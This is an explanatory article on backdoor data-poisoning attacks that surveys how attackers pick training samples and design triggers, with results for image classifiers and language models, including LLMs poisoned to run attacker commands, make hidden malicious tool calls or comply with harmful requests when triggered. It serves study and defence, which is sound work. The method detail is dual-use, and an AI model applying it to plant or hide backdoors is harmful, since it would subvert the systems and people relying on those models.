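# How backdoor poisoning attacks choose training samples and design triggers under constraints

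## What a backdoor poisoning attack is

In a backdoor poisoning attack, the attacker alters a small part of a machine-learning model's training data so that the trained model behaves normally on ordinary inputs but gives an output the attacker chose when an input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. Testing the model on ordinary inputs therefore gives the developer no obvious reason to suspect an attack. Such attacks are possible because few developers make all their own training data. They gather it from the web, buy it or accept it from users. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras et al., 2020) notes that conventional computer security aims to keep outsiders out of a system, whereas dataset builders often seek data from them. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, but researchers have also planted backdoors in text classifiers, malware detectors,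 models of source code and language models.

An attacker who can modify only a few of many thousands of training samples has to decide which ones to modify and what trigger to add to them. Early attacks used randomly chosen samples and hand-picked triggers. Much of the later research tries to improve one of these two choices, under constraints that vary from paper to paper.

### From training data to triggered input

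An image classifier is a function f(x; θ) that takes an image x and returns a label, where θ stands for the model's parameters, often many millions of numbers. The developer trains it on a set D of N pairs (x, y), each an input with its correct label. A loss function L measures how far the model's output is from the label, and the training algorithm looks for parameters that make the total loss over D small. Nobody can in general find the best parameters for a deep neural network, as *Narcissus* (Zeng, Pan and colleagues, 2022) notes, so the standard practice is stochastic gradient descent. This algorithm calculates which change in θ would lower the loss on a small batch of examples, takes a small step in that direction, and repeats until the loss settles near a local minimum. The developer then checks accuracy on test inputs that weren't used in training. The model can learn to rely on any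 regularity in D that lowers the loss, whether or not a person would accept it as a reason for the label. A backdoor is a regularity of this kind that somebody has put in D on purpose.

Li, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Explore the Effect of Data Selection on Poison Efficiency in Backdoor Attacks*, divide the attacker's work into selection, construction and poisoning. The attacker first selects some clean samples. A trigger function τ(x) turns each clean input x into a triggered version, for instance by pasting a small square into one corner. In the most common kind of attack, the attacker also replaces the correct label with the target label t, the output the attacker wants for triggered inputs. The altered samples form the poison set, which the attacker adds back into the training data. In the usual scenario, described in *Stealthy Backdoor Attack via Confidence-driven Sampling* (2023),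 the attacker then uploads the data to the internet, and victims download it and train on it without knowing it is poisoned. The victims choose the architecture and run the training themselves, and the model they train is called the victim model. Later, the attacker applies the trigger to a new input x that was not in the training set and submits τ(x) to the model. If the attack has worked, the model returns t.

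Goldblum and colleagues give the standard explanation for why a model learns to associate the trigger with the target label. If a picture of a cat has a small patch in the corner and the label "truck", the patch is the only thing that ties the picture to "truck", because everything else in it fits "cat" and thousands of clean cat pictures are still labelled "cat". A large network could in principle memorise each poisoned picture separately, but the attack relies on the shared patch being easier to learn. Accuracy on ordinary test images hardly changes, because none of them contains the patch.

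Li and colleagues add the poisoned samples to the complete training set, whereas *Diversity Matters* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) replaces the original samples with them. When only a handful of samples are poisoned, the two methods produce datasets of nearly the same size, but only the first keeps the clean version of each poisoned picture in the data with its correct label.

### How it differs from other attacks

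Adversarial examples, the best-known attack on image classifiers, also involve small changes to an input. In that attack, the attacker doesn't interfere with training, but searches for a change to a given input that makes a normally trained model err. A backdoor attacker chooses the trigger in advance and poisons the training data so that the model learns to respond to it. The same trigger should then work on almost any input, and on any model trained on the poisoned data. Goldblum and colleagues acknowledge that some adversarial changes also carry over between inputs and models, though less effectively.

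According to the US standards agency's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, NIST (2025), backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that require control of both training data and test inputs. Targeted poisoning requires control of only the training data, which the attacker alters so that the model errs on one or a few particular test inputs. The attacker must know these inputs beforehand but doesn't alter them. *Witches' Brew* (2020), a targeted poisoning method, describes the backdoor setting as a trade-off in which the attacker can target images unknown at training time but must be able to alter them at test time.

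Availability poisoning has the cruder aim of making the model perform badly overall. In an early case, researchers trained a spam filter on spam containing many words from legitimate mail, and the filter began to block legitimate mail. NIST notes that ordinary performance monitoring usually exposes such attacks because accuracy falls for everyone. A backdoor attack has to leave the monitored accuracy almost unchanged.

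Data poisoning is only one way to plant a backdoor. Corallo, Conti and colleagues (2026), in *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?*, distinguish it from attacks in which the adversary runs the training procedure or edits a finished model. An adversary with that access can set the parameters by hand and has little need to limit the number of poisoned samples. An attacker who can only poison data controls neither the training process nor the final model, and *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (2020) includes this limit in its definition of a data collection attack. The choice of samples and trigger matters so much because this attacker can influence the model only through a training run that somebody else designs.

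### The two starting points of 2017

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) considers a user who outsources training to a malicious company and gets back a finished model. Its first experiments used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and a trigger of one bright pixel or a small group of pixels in a corner. The attacker took random training images, added triggered copies with false labels to the training set, and retrained the network. The single-pixel experiments covered all 90 ways of turning one digit into another. The error on clean digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and the network failed to assign the false label to at most 0.09% of triggered digits.

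They then attacked a traffic-sign model, using triggers about the size of a sticky note. With a yellow square as the trigger, the model labelled 90.3% of stop signs as speed-limit signs, while average accuracy on clean signs fell from 90.0% to 89.3%. A picture of a bomb worked on 94.2% of stop signs, but accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%, a drop that the average partly hides. They also photographed a stop sign near their office with a real yellow note stuck on it, and the model labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

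In Gu and colleagues' threat model, the attacker may change the training settings or even the model's parameters, and they did adjust the settings for some of the digit attacks to make training converge. The attacker was therefore the trainer, who used poisoned data to carry out the attack. Later papers that test "BadNets" generally mean only the patch, used by an attacker who controls only the data.

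That weaker attacker comes from the other paper. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, assumed an adversary who knows neither the victim's model nor its training set and can only slip in a few samples. One of their triggers is a whole image k, such as a cartoon or random noise, which the attacker blends faintly into the picture:

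τ(x) = αk + (1 − α)x

The number α, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly the pattern shows. One test used a face-recognition model and around 600,000 images of 1,283 people. With 115 poisoned samples and a noise pattern, the model gave the target label to over 97% of triggered faces. Its accuracy on clean faces was 97.82%, against 97.83% for a model without poison. The pattern was blended more strongly at test time than in the training images, and at equal strength the success rate was about 54%. The trigger that the attacker later uses need not be identical to the one the victim trains on, and the difference can greatly affect the success rate.

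Another experiment in the same paper shows how much the choice of trigger can matter. The triggers were pictures of glasses, faint in the training images and solid at test time. With 57 poisoned samples each, attacks using purple sunglasses succeeded more than 90% of the time, while attacks using large black-framed glasses succeeded 7.25% of the time. Chen and colleagues tentatively suggest that the sunglasses give the model more to learn from because they change a larger area around the eyes.

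### The design problem

It helps to write the attacker's problem down in one place. Let C be the candidate pool, the training samples that the attacker is able to alter. The attacker chooses a set S from C and a trigger function τ. Poisoning the samples in S produces a new training set, D(S, τ), and training on it produces the victim's parameters, θ(S, τ). The aim is to

maximise over S and τ: Pr[ f(τ(x); θ(S, τ)) = t ]

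where θ(S, τ) = the θ that minimises Σ L(f(x; θ), y), summed over all (x, y) in D(S, τ).

The probability in the upper line is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of eligible triggered test inputs that receive the target output. Inputs whose correct label is already t normally do not count as eligible. The choice of S and τ has to respect these limits:

- The set S contains B samples, where B is the poison budget. Divided by N, the budget gives the poisoning rate.
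- Clean accuracy, the victim model's accuracy on test inputs without a trigger, stays within a small margin of what training on the untouched data would have given.
- The labels obey a rule. In a dirty-label attack every poisoned sample receives the label t. In a clean-label attack every sample keeps its correct label.
- The triggered input stays close to the original: ‖τ(x) − x‖ ≤ δ, for some stated norm and some small δ. This is the distance bound.

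These limits interact. A clean-label attacker who wants the model to associate the trigger with class t must put it on samples that already belong to t, so the label rule restricts the candidate pool to a single class. A bound on the largest change to any one pixel can rule out a corner patch, which changes a few pixels a great deal, but allow a blended pattern, which changes every pixel a little. Many attacks have no formal distance bound and rely on the trigger looking inconspicuous. Researchers mostly measure clean accuracy after the attack instead of building it into the search, and both success measures have weaknesses.

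### One optimisation inside another

The term θ(S, τ) makes this problem hard, because to evaluate a choice of samples and trigger, the attacker must know what model the victim's training would produce, and that training is itself a minimisation. This is a bilevel problem, in which the objective of the attacker's outer optimisation depends on the solution to the victim's inner one. Goldblum and colleagues argue that data poisoning in general has this form, and that methods not framed this way are heuristics for the same problem.

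*Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) describes the textbook procedure, in which the attacker trains the model on the current poisoned data until the inner problem reaches a local minimum, uses the trained model to improve the poisoned data, and repeats. This was practical for support vector machines and other simple models because researchers could solve the inner problem exactly. In a deep network, calculating how a small change in one poisoned image would alter the final model requires tracing the effect back through every step of stochastic gradient descent, which *Witches' Brew* calls intractable. *Penalty Method for Inversion-Free Deep Bilevel Optimization* (2019) cites a proof that bilevel problems are NP-hard even with a linear outer problem and a quadratic inner one, a much simpler case than training a neural network. This means that no efficient method for solving bilevel problems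 in general is known.

S is hard to choose because the choice is discrete. A sample is either in the set or out of it, so the attacker can't adjust it gradually and check for improvement, as they can with a pixel. There are roughly 5 × 10⁷⁴ ways to choose 20 images from a pool of 45,000. Comparing any two exactly would require training a model on each, probably several times, because training is random and the same poison set can do better in one run than in another. The attacker also doesn't usually know the victim's architecture or settings, so even a perfect solution would be for the wrong inner problem.

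Attackers therefore use approximations. A common one is to simulate only a few steps of training instead of the whole run. Goldblum and colleagues recount that the first version of this for neural networks needed so much memory that it crafted one poisoned sample at a time, for a single-layer network. A later method, MetaPoison, worked on realistic networks but needed many graphics processors and a collection of models at different stages of training. *Witches' Brew* adjusts the poisoned images, without simulating training, until the training step they cause points in the same direction as the step the attacker wants. Other attackers train or borrow a surrogate model to stand in for the victim model, or score the candidate samples and choose the highest-scoring ones.

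The approximation can narrow an attack's scope as well as reduce accuracy. Zeng and colleagues point out that Sleeper Agent, a clean-label attack, starts from a general bilevel problem in which triggered inputs of any class should be classified as the target class. But its algorithm compares samples from one source class with samples from the target class, and the resulting attack works only for that source class.

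### What the attacker knows and controls

The difficulty of a poisoning attack depends on what the attacker can see and what the attacker can change, and having one kind of access does not always mean having the other. NIST calls an attack white-box if the attacker knows everything about the system, including its training data, black-box if the attacker knows almost nothing, and grey-box in between. Papers on poisoning use these terms more loosely. In *Diversity Matters*, Yang and colleagues let the attacker study the entire clean training set but call the setting black-box because the victim's model and training procedure remain hidden. Under NIST's definitions, this would be grey-box.

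At the other end, the attacker supplies data for only one class. *Wicked Oddities* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) gives the examples of a plant-recognition project in which each contributor photographs the species of one region, and a face-recognition system in which users upload pictures of themselves. Each contributor sees and controls one class and knows nothing about the other classes or the model. Zeng and colleagues assume a slightly better-informed attacker, who has examples of the target class and a general idea of the task, and so can collect related images elsewhere. *Checkerboard* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the attacker chooses a trigger before looking at any image and needs target-class images only to have something to put it on.

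| Attacker in | Sees | Can change | Chooses labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gu and colleagues | The user's training set | Data, training settings, parameters | Yes |
| Yang and colleagues, *Diversity Matters* | The whole training set | B samples from outside the target class | Yes |
| Chen and colleagues | None of the training set | Adds a few samples | Yes |
| Zeng and colleagues | Target-class examples and related outside images | Some of the samples it supplies | No |
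| Nguyen and colleagues | The target class; in one variant, outside images too | Some samples in that class | No |
| Yang and colleagues, *Checkerboard* | The target class, once the trigger is fixed | Some samples in that class | No |

Nguyen and colleagues believe theirs is the most constrained data-poisoning threat. That is a fair description of their attacker's control, but less clearly of its knowledge, since the attacker in Chen and colleagues' work sees no training data. That attacker can, however, attach false labels, a considerable power that not every attacker has. NIST gives the example of malware detection, where anyone can submit a file to a shared threat database but antivirus engines or other outside tools decide its label.

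How an experiment implements its stated assumptions also matters. Chen and colleagues gave their attacker no access to the victim's training images, as stated, but the attacker poisoned faces from a separate portion of the same dataset, which showed the same people in the same kind of video frame. Access to similarly distributed data is a standard grey-box assumption, but a real outsider might only have less suitable pictures.

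### A worked example

CIFAR-10, the dataset these papers use most, has 50,000 small training images in ten classes of 5,000. If the budget B is 20, the poisoning rate is 20 / 50,000, or 0.04%, and each pass through the training data includes 20 triggered images and 49,980 clean ones.

A dirty-label attacker takes the 20 images from the 45,000 outside the target class and relabels them, so the target class grows to 5,020. A clean-label attacker takes them from the 5,000 images already in the target class, so the class sizes stay the same. Either way, about 0.4% of the images with the target label carry the trigger, ten times the share in the whole dataset. The attack success rate is measured on the 9,000 of the 10,000 test images that belong to other classes. A rate of 90% means that the model assigns the target label to 8,100 of them once the trigger is added.

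A poisoning rate can be given as a share of the target class or of all the training data, and papers use both. When Nguyen and colleagues poison 5%, 10% or 20% of the target class in CIFAR-10, they alter 0.5%, 1% or 2% of the training data. If the classes are equal in size, the target-class rate is the global rate multiplied by the number of classes. *Checkerboard*, by Yang and colleagues, reports an attack on 100 classes from the ImageNet photo collection that uses 520 poisoned images, or 0.4% of the training data. If those classes are about equal in size, the 520 images make up about 40% of the target class.

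The 2017 face-recognition attack by Chen and colleagues used 57 poisoned samples, less than 0.01% of the dataset's 600,000 images. But the average person in the dataset had fewer than 500 pictures, so the poisoned samples would make up about a tenth of the pictures labeled with a typical target's name. Chen and colleagues also drew the same number of pictures per person in every pass through the data, so how often the trigger appeared in training depended on its share of the target's pictures.

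## How many poisoned samples are needed

Papers can report the number of altered samples as well as the two poisoning rates. In *Checkerboard*, Yang and colleagues report all three figures for a clean-label attack on four image datasets, including CelebA-8 (celebrity faces sorted into eight classes) and IN-100 (the 100-class ImageNet subset).

| Dataset | Altered images | Share of all data | Share of target class | ASR |
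|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 20 | 0.04% | 0.4% | 95.72% |
| CIFAR-100 | 50 | 0.1% | 10% | 96.39% |
| CelebA-8 | 20 | 0.012% | 0.043% | 100% |
| IN-100 | 520 | 0.4% | 40% | 83.76% |

For IN-100, the paper's abstract gives a poisoning rate of 0.4% of the whole training set, but the attacker alters 40% of the target class's 1,300 images. Even poisoning the entire class would raise the global rate to only about 1%. Readers need the 40% figure to judge how much of a class an attacker must control, or how many altered images an auditor of that class would come across.

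None of the three figures predicts ASR across datasets. CelebA-8 has the smallest shares and the highest ASR, while IN-100 has the largest shares and the lowest ASR, despite a stronger trigger. Yang and colleagues suggest that the trigger stands out against smooth faces and is harder to learn in IN-100's larger, more textured images. The datasets also differ in resolution and number of classes, so the cause can't be determined from this comparison.

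### What a few more samples buy

On CIFAR-10, a single altered image gave an average ASR of 74.41% over five runs, and 20 gave 95.72%. Models trained without poison gave the target label to only 5.20% of triggered images, so the single poisoned image accounts for nearly all of the 74.41%. The average doesn't show whether the five models had similar ASRs or whether a few high ones offset a very low one.

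On IN-100, altering 460 images gave an ASR of 59.23%, lower than altering a single image gave on CIFAR-10. Altering 520 images raised the ASR to 83.76%. The extra 60 images were less than 5% of the target class but added almost 25 percentage points. When ASR rises this steeply with the number of altered images, testing two methods at slightly different budgets could greatly exaggerate the difference between them.

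A stronger trigger at test time can partly make up for having few poisoned samples. When Yang and colleagues made the trigger 1.5 times as strong at test time as in training, the attack success rate was 95.87% with a single poisoned CIFAR-10 image, and 74.18% and 98.14% with 460 and 520 poisoned IN-100 images, respectively. The number of poisoned samples needed is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the test-time trigger strength.

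The victim's architecture matters too. With 20 altered CIFAR-10 images, four convolutional networks, the traditional design for image classifiers, had ASRs between 89% and 99%. Two small vision transformers, which use the architecture behind most language models, had much lower ones:

| Transformer | ASR, 20 images | ASR, 100 images | Clean accuracy, 20 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCT | 50.23% | 76.06% | 88.35% |
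| ViT-Small | 35.77% | 53.58% | 83.81% |

Yang and colleagues point out that transformers generally need more data when trained from scratch, and that these two also learned the ordinary task less well than the convolutional networks. On this account, the transformers learn the backdoor poorly because they learn poorly from 50,000 small images in general. Another experiment supports this explanation, but only indirectly, because it used a different dataset and a much larger budget. Swin-T, a transformer already trained on the full ImageNet collection, had an ASR of 79.21% after fine-tuning on the poisoned IN-100 data, close to the 82.13% of ResNet-50, a convolutional network.

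Success can depend heavily on which samples the attacker picks, even when the model, trigger and number of poisoned samples are fixed. In *Pick Your Poison*, Muhamed, Diab and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a language model with different poison sets of the same size and found success rates from 3% to 80%.

### Why a few samples can be enough

One explanation is that large models have spare capacity after learning the ordinary task. *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (Manoj and Blum, 2021) formalized this idea. For example, suppose all the clean data lie on a flat sheet in three-dimensional space, and the classifier is a plane cutting through the sheet, with one class on each side. The trigger lifts a point off the sheet. The plane can then tilt about the line where it crosses the sheet until the lifted points fall on the target side. The line doesn't move, so every clean point keeps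 its label. In general, a linear classifier in d dimensions has at least d − s spare directions of this kind if the data occupy only s dimensions.

Manoj and Blum call the general quantity memorisation capacity. It is the largest number of separate sets of irrelevant inputs that the available models can label in any combination while still agreeing with the correct classifier on ordinary data. They prove that if this capacity, counted over the inputs that the permitted triggers can produce, is zero, no attack can meet their conditions for success. If it is at least one, an attack exists, and a sufficient number of poisoned samples is of the order of

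m = (VC + log(1/δ)) / ε

Here ε is the share of triggered inputs on which the attack may fail, δ is the probability that the attack as a whole fails, and VC is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, a standard measure of how flexible a class of models is.

The proof starts from spare capacity, which guarantees that some available model fits the clean and poisoned samples without error. Manoj and Blum assume that training finds a model with the fewest possible errors, which here means none, so the trained model gives the target label to all m poisoned samples. If a model labels enough randomly drawn triggered samples this way, then with high probability it will label nearly all new ones the same way. The formula doesn't include the number of clean samples, so the poisoned share can shrink towards zero as the clean data grow.

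The theorem assumes two classes, neither of them rare, and a perfect classifier among the available models. It also depends heavily on the assumption that the poisoned samples carry false labels, because a model can then be error-free only if it responds to the trigger. In a clean-label attack, the model can fit every poisoned sample from its ordinary content without using the trigger. Manoj and Blum exclude clean-label attacks, so their result doesn't cover the *Checkerboard* experiments.

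The formula also does not explain why as few as 20 poisoned samples can be enough. The VC dimension of a deep network is roughly at least as large as its number of parameters, usually millions, so the guarantee would require more poisoned samples than CIFAR-10 has images. The theorem gives a reason why the required number need not grow with the amount of clean data. The number is presumably so low in practice because of which error-free models stochastic gradient descent tends to find, but the theorem does not distinguish between these models.

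Wang, Kundu and colleagues (2023), in *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective*, study the size and direction of the trigger. Their attacker poisons each training sample with probability ρ, adding the same vector η to the input and changing the label to the target. They call the attack successful if the poisoned model's risk, meaning its expected loss, is at most a constant multiple of a clean model's ordinary risk, both on clean inputs and on triggered ones. Their first theorem bounds the risk on triggered inputs:

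R(triggered) ≤ R(mixture)/ρ + C·(h/ρ)^α

R(mixture) is the model's risk on the whole mixture of clean and poisoned data, and C and α are constants that depend on the loss function. The bound depends on the trigger through h, the probability that a clean input lies further than a quarter of the trigger's length from its class average, measured along the trigger's direction. The bound uses the larger of the two classes' values of h. h is smaller when the trigger is longer or points in a direction along which clean inputs hardly vary. In such a direction, even a short trigger moves an input to a region with almost no clean data, where the model can learn a new label without harming its other predictions.

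Wang and colleagues prove that, for normally distributed data, the best trigger of a given length points in the direction of least variation. If the poisoned share is fixed, the trigger's squared length has to grow in proportion to the logarithm of the number of training samples. If the data don't vary at all in some direction, a trigger in that direction succeeds at any length. Image data often come close to having such a direction, and Wang and colleagues offer this as an explanation for why triggers that people can't see can work. In a simulation with 100 two-dimensional training points, a fifth of them poisoned, the error on triggered inputs was lowest when the trigger pointed in the direction of least variation, as predicted.

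These results also assume that the density of each class falls steadily with distance from its average, that the loss is reasonably smooth, and that training converges as fast on poisoned data as on clean data. The trigger is a constant vector and the labels are false, so the theory again does not cover clean-label attacks. The bound is also too loose to be much use at low poisoning rates. At the CIFAR-10 rate of 0.04%, 1/ρ is 2,500, so for a loss between 0 and 1 the bound is informative only if the risk on the mixture is below 0.0004.

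Wang and colleagues leave open whether an attack can succeed as the share of poisoned samples goes to zero, and conjecture that the answer depends on the data and the learning algorithm. Manoj and Blum can answer yes because they assume noise-free labels and a learner that fits them perfectly. In both analyses, the better triggers move inputs into regions with no clean data, and the checkerboard trigger is based on a similar idea.

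### Count or share in language models

Language models train on so much text that it matters greatly whether an attack needs a fixed number of poisoned documents or a fixed share of the training data. If it needs 0.1% of the data, a training set ten times larger requires ten times as many poisoned documents, but if it needs a fixed number, the larger set gives no extra protection.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested how many poisoned samples a backdoor needs by training 72 models from scratch. The models ranged from 600 million to 13 billion parameters and usually trained on about 20 tokens (pieces of text) per parameter, so the largest received over 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. The training data contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, which taught the model to produce gibberish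 after a trigger. Souly and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity, a measure of how hard text is to predict, by more than 50.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

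Model size and data size grew together in this design. The extra clean data could have weakened the attack while larger models, which can learn from fewer examples, offset that effect. To separate the two, Souly and colleagues also trained the two smaller model sizes on half and double the usual amount of data, and again found similar attack success for the same number of poisoned documents. These runs cover a fourfold range of clean data at a fixed model size, much less than the range in the main comparison.

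Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they resumed the training of an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. The attack worked about equally well at poisoning rates from 0.1% to 5% once the model had trained on the same number of poisoned samples. The model needed more poisoned samples when many of them were in the same batch. They suspect that it needs a certain number of successive training steps that include poison, which would mean that the number of poisoned samples matters partly because it reflects the number of those steps.

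Researchers used fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset, to teach a model with 8 billion parameters to comply with harmful requests only when the trigger was present. For a given number of poisoned samples, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 samples made little difference to the attack's success. However, the clean data always included one refused harmful request without the trigger for every poisoned sample. These refusals were the clean examples most similar to the poison, and their number rose with the number of poisoned samples, so only the amount of harmless instruction data varied independently.

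The near-constant number is constant only for a given behaviour and training set-up. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs* tested narrow behaviours that are easy to measure, and its pretraining backdoors did not survive post-training, the later stages that turn a raw model into an assistant. Other work has found quite different thresholds:

- *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) puts the threshold for a one-word compliant reply at around 50 poisoned examples, for fine-tuning sets of 1,000 to 10,000 and models of 1 to 8 billion parameters.
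- Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026), in *SilentCall*, fine-tuned a model 161 times to make a hidden malicious tool call, varying the poisoned and clean examples separately. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples reached 90% ASR, even when the poison was almost half of the data.
- Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, poisoned pretraining data so that an agent would run an attacker's command, and then put the model through full post-training. With 2,500 poisoned documents, a model with 4 billion parameters produced the command at least once in 32 attempts on only 1.4% of triggered prompts, against 20.0% with 200 times as much poison.

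Each of these two figures comes from a single training run, and Hu and colleagues kept the corpus the same size, so count and share fell together. Their result can't show which of the two matters, but it shows that 250 documents is not a general figure for backdoors. Pallakonda and colleagues provide better evidence for count, although their clean data varied only fourfold, from 795 to 3,181 examples. Chance also had a large influence near the threshold, where four runs with the same data and almost the same training loss had ASRs ranging from 23% to 99.7%.

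In *SilentCall*, the number of poisoned examples determined whether a model learned the malicious behaviour, while their share of the data affected whether the model confined it to the trigger. When poisoned examples did not outnumber clean ones, 31 of the 36 successfully backdoored models made the malicious call on at most 2% of ordinary prompts. When poisoned examples were the majority, only 7 of 27 models were this selective.

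### When clean data strengthens the poison

Souly and colleagues found that extra clean data did little to weaken an attack. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found cases where it helps the attack. In their main experiment, a model instructed to answer only in German wrote lists of numbers containing no German. Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of the original model on 5,000 of these lists, each paired with a prompt containing a particular name, the trigger. This model never answered in German. When they added 100,000 lists written by the model without the German instruction, paired with prompts containing other names or no name, the fine-tuned model responded in German to 72.0% of test prompts with the trigger name and to none of the others.

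Longer training alone doesn't explain this, because the poisoned lists by themselves still had no effect when the model trained on them for as many steps as on the largest mixture. Using twenty times as many poisoned lists, again without clean ones, led to German in at most 4.0% of answers. With the total fixed at 30,000 lists, the success rate peaked at 58.7% when 30% of the lists were poisoned and fell to zero when all were poisoned.

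Clarke and colleagues propose that the poisoned data alone leave it unclear whether the German goes with the number task or the name, because every poisoned example contains both. Training tends to link the German to the task, and clean examples of the same task without the name rule out that link. Consistent with this explanation, the model produced no German at all when general instruction data replaced the clean lists.

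They found a similar effect in a small image classifier. They poisoned its training set with 500 handwritten digits from 0 to 4, each with a white patch and the label 7. They then tested it on patched 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s, which the attacker had never poisoned, and the classifier labelled 9.8% of these as 7. Adding 9,000 clean digits from 0 to 4 to the training set raised this rate to 60.5%, whereas adding 9,000 clean 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s lowered it to 6.2%. The backdoor worked almost every time on patched digits from 0 to 4 with or without the extra data, so the clean digits mattered for spreading it to other classes. Most image attacks already supply this contrast between clean and patched images of the same classes, because they leave thousands of clean pictures of the poisoned classes in the training set.

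A simple regression model reproduces the general pattern. It predicts that the trained model will show a fraction L of the behaviour when the trigger is present:

L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c))

The numbers of poisoned and clean examples are n_p and n_c. The factor q runs from 0, for unrelated clean data, to 1, for clean data that match the poison except for the trigger. The constants a and c express how hard it is for training to link the behaviour to the task and to the trigger, respectively, and c is much larger than a. Clarke and colleagues use a = 50 and c = 1,500 as an illustration. With 5,000 poisoned examples and no clean ones, L is about 0.03. Adding 100,000 matching clean examples raises it to 0.76, and more clean data cannot raise it above 0.77. With 500 poisoned examples, the maximum is 0.25.

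The formula uses the number of poisoned examples and the number of matching clean examples, not the poisoned share of the dataset. With plenty of matching clean data, the last term almost disappears and only the number of poisoned examples matters, as Souly and colleagues found. Their fine-tuning data included a matching refusal for every poisoned sample, so it would have supplied the contrast from the start. This could reconcile the two papers, but neither has tested it.

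Apart from the digit classifier, *Homeopathic Learning* tested two small language models, which it fine-tuned, mostly with a method that trains only a small set of added parameters. The regression model leaves out the training algorithm, yet the German backdoor failed to appear when Clarke and colleagues replaced their usual algorithm with plain stochastic gradient descent. The regression model also can't explain why one of the two language models learned the backdoor from 50,000 poisoned examples with no clean data. Finally, the formula puts no limit on the benefit of dilution, but once the average batch contained less than one poisoned example, adding more clean data weakened the backdoor.

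## Wrong labels, correct labels and unaltered images

The theorems of Manoj and Blum and of Wang and colleagues assume that the poisoned samples have false labels. To measure how much the label matters, Zeng and colleagues tested two standard triggers, a corner patch and a faintly blended image, with both false labels (dirty-label) and correct labels (clean-label). They poisoned 25 CIFAR-10 images, or 0.05% of the training data.

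| Trigger | ASR, changed labels | ASR, correct labels |
|---|---|---|
| Corner patch | 88.12% | 2.60% |
| Blended image | 77.99% | 1.40% |

When a patched image has a false label, as in Goldblum and colleagues' example of the cat labelled "truck", only the patch predicts the label. When a picture of a bird carries a patch and its correct label, the beak and feathers already predict "bird", so the model gains little by learning the patch as well. The usual loss is −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to a training image's label, and the image pushes the model's score for that label upwards with a strength of 1 − p. This strength is 0.01 for a bird that the model already recognises with p = 0.99, compared with 0.99 for a frog labelled "bird" with p = 0.01.

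A clean-label attacker's trigger also has to transfer to other classes. It must work on frogs, ships and trucks at test time, but the model was trained with it only on birds. A dirty-label attacker can train the model on exactly the combination needed later, a triggered picture of something else with the label "bird". Transfer can be poor even with false labels, as in Clarke and colleagues' digit experiment, where the patch often failed on digits that the attacker had never poisoned.

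A false label doesn't guarantee that an attack will succeed. When Zeng and colleagues changed the labels of 50 triggered images in Tiny-ImageNet, a set of 100,000 small photos in 200 classes, both triggers stayed below a 0.5% attack success rate (ASR). Attacks can also work with correct labels. A trigger that they computed to resemble the target class reached 97.36% ASR with 25 correctly labelled CIFAR-10 images. Simply adding more patched images is an inefficient way to make an attack work with correct labels. In *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019) put a patch on a quarter of the target class, 1,250 images, and the ASR passed 50% for only one of the ten possible target classes. With false labels, about 75 images were enough.

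### Making the picture harder to recognise

Attackers accept the handicap of using correct labels because false labels can expose the attack. Turner and colleagues trained a classifier on 1,024 trusted images and used it to calculate the loss of every image in a CIFAR-10 training set containing 100 mislabelled, patched images. About 20 of the 300 images with the highest loss were poisoned, whereas a random sample of 300 would contain fewer than one on average. Anyone inspecting those 300 images would see mislabelled examples, such as a patched frog labelled "bird".

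Their solution was to keep the label correct but make the rest of the picture a poor guide to it. One method uses a generative adversarial network (GAN), a model that produces realistic images, to blend a target-class picture slightly towards another class. The other method uses adversarial examples. The attacker takes an independently trained model with parameters θ and looks for

x′ that maximises L(f(x′; θ), y), subject to ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

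where y is the correct label and ε limits the change. The attacker then adds the patch to x′ and leaves the label alone. Here the adversarial example goes into the training data, so that the victim model struggles to recognise the bird and relies on the patch instead.

Turner and colleagues kept the changes small enough that every picture they inspected still matched its label. With changes of that size, 75 altered images gave an ASR above 50% for half of the target classes. They also tracked the loss on 300 poisoned car pictures during training. It was about as low as on clean pictures, and often lower, but it stayed high to the end of training when they removed the patch from the same pictures. This is good evidence for the proposed mechanism, because the model never learned to recognise these cars without the patch.

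The GAN method worked less well, although it also produces pictures that are hard to classify. Turner and colleagues suggest that its pictures are blurred and contain few strong features, so the model learns only a weak link between the patch and the label, which the features of a sharp test picture easily override. An adversarial example contains strong features of a wrong class, so the model has to learn to follow the patch despite them, as it will need to at test time. Adding a little random noise to the pictures before the patch made the attack stronger, and adding a lot made it weaker, as this explanation predicts.

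Both methods require extra knowledge. The attacker needs pictures from other classes as well as the target class, and Turner and colleagues mostly assumed that the attacker also knows the victim's architecture and training procedure. An attack that mixed in the pixels of pictures from a similar dataset, without using a GAN, worked less well but still better than the plain patch.

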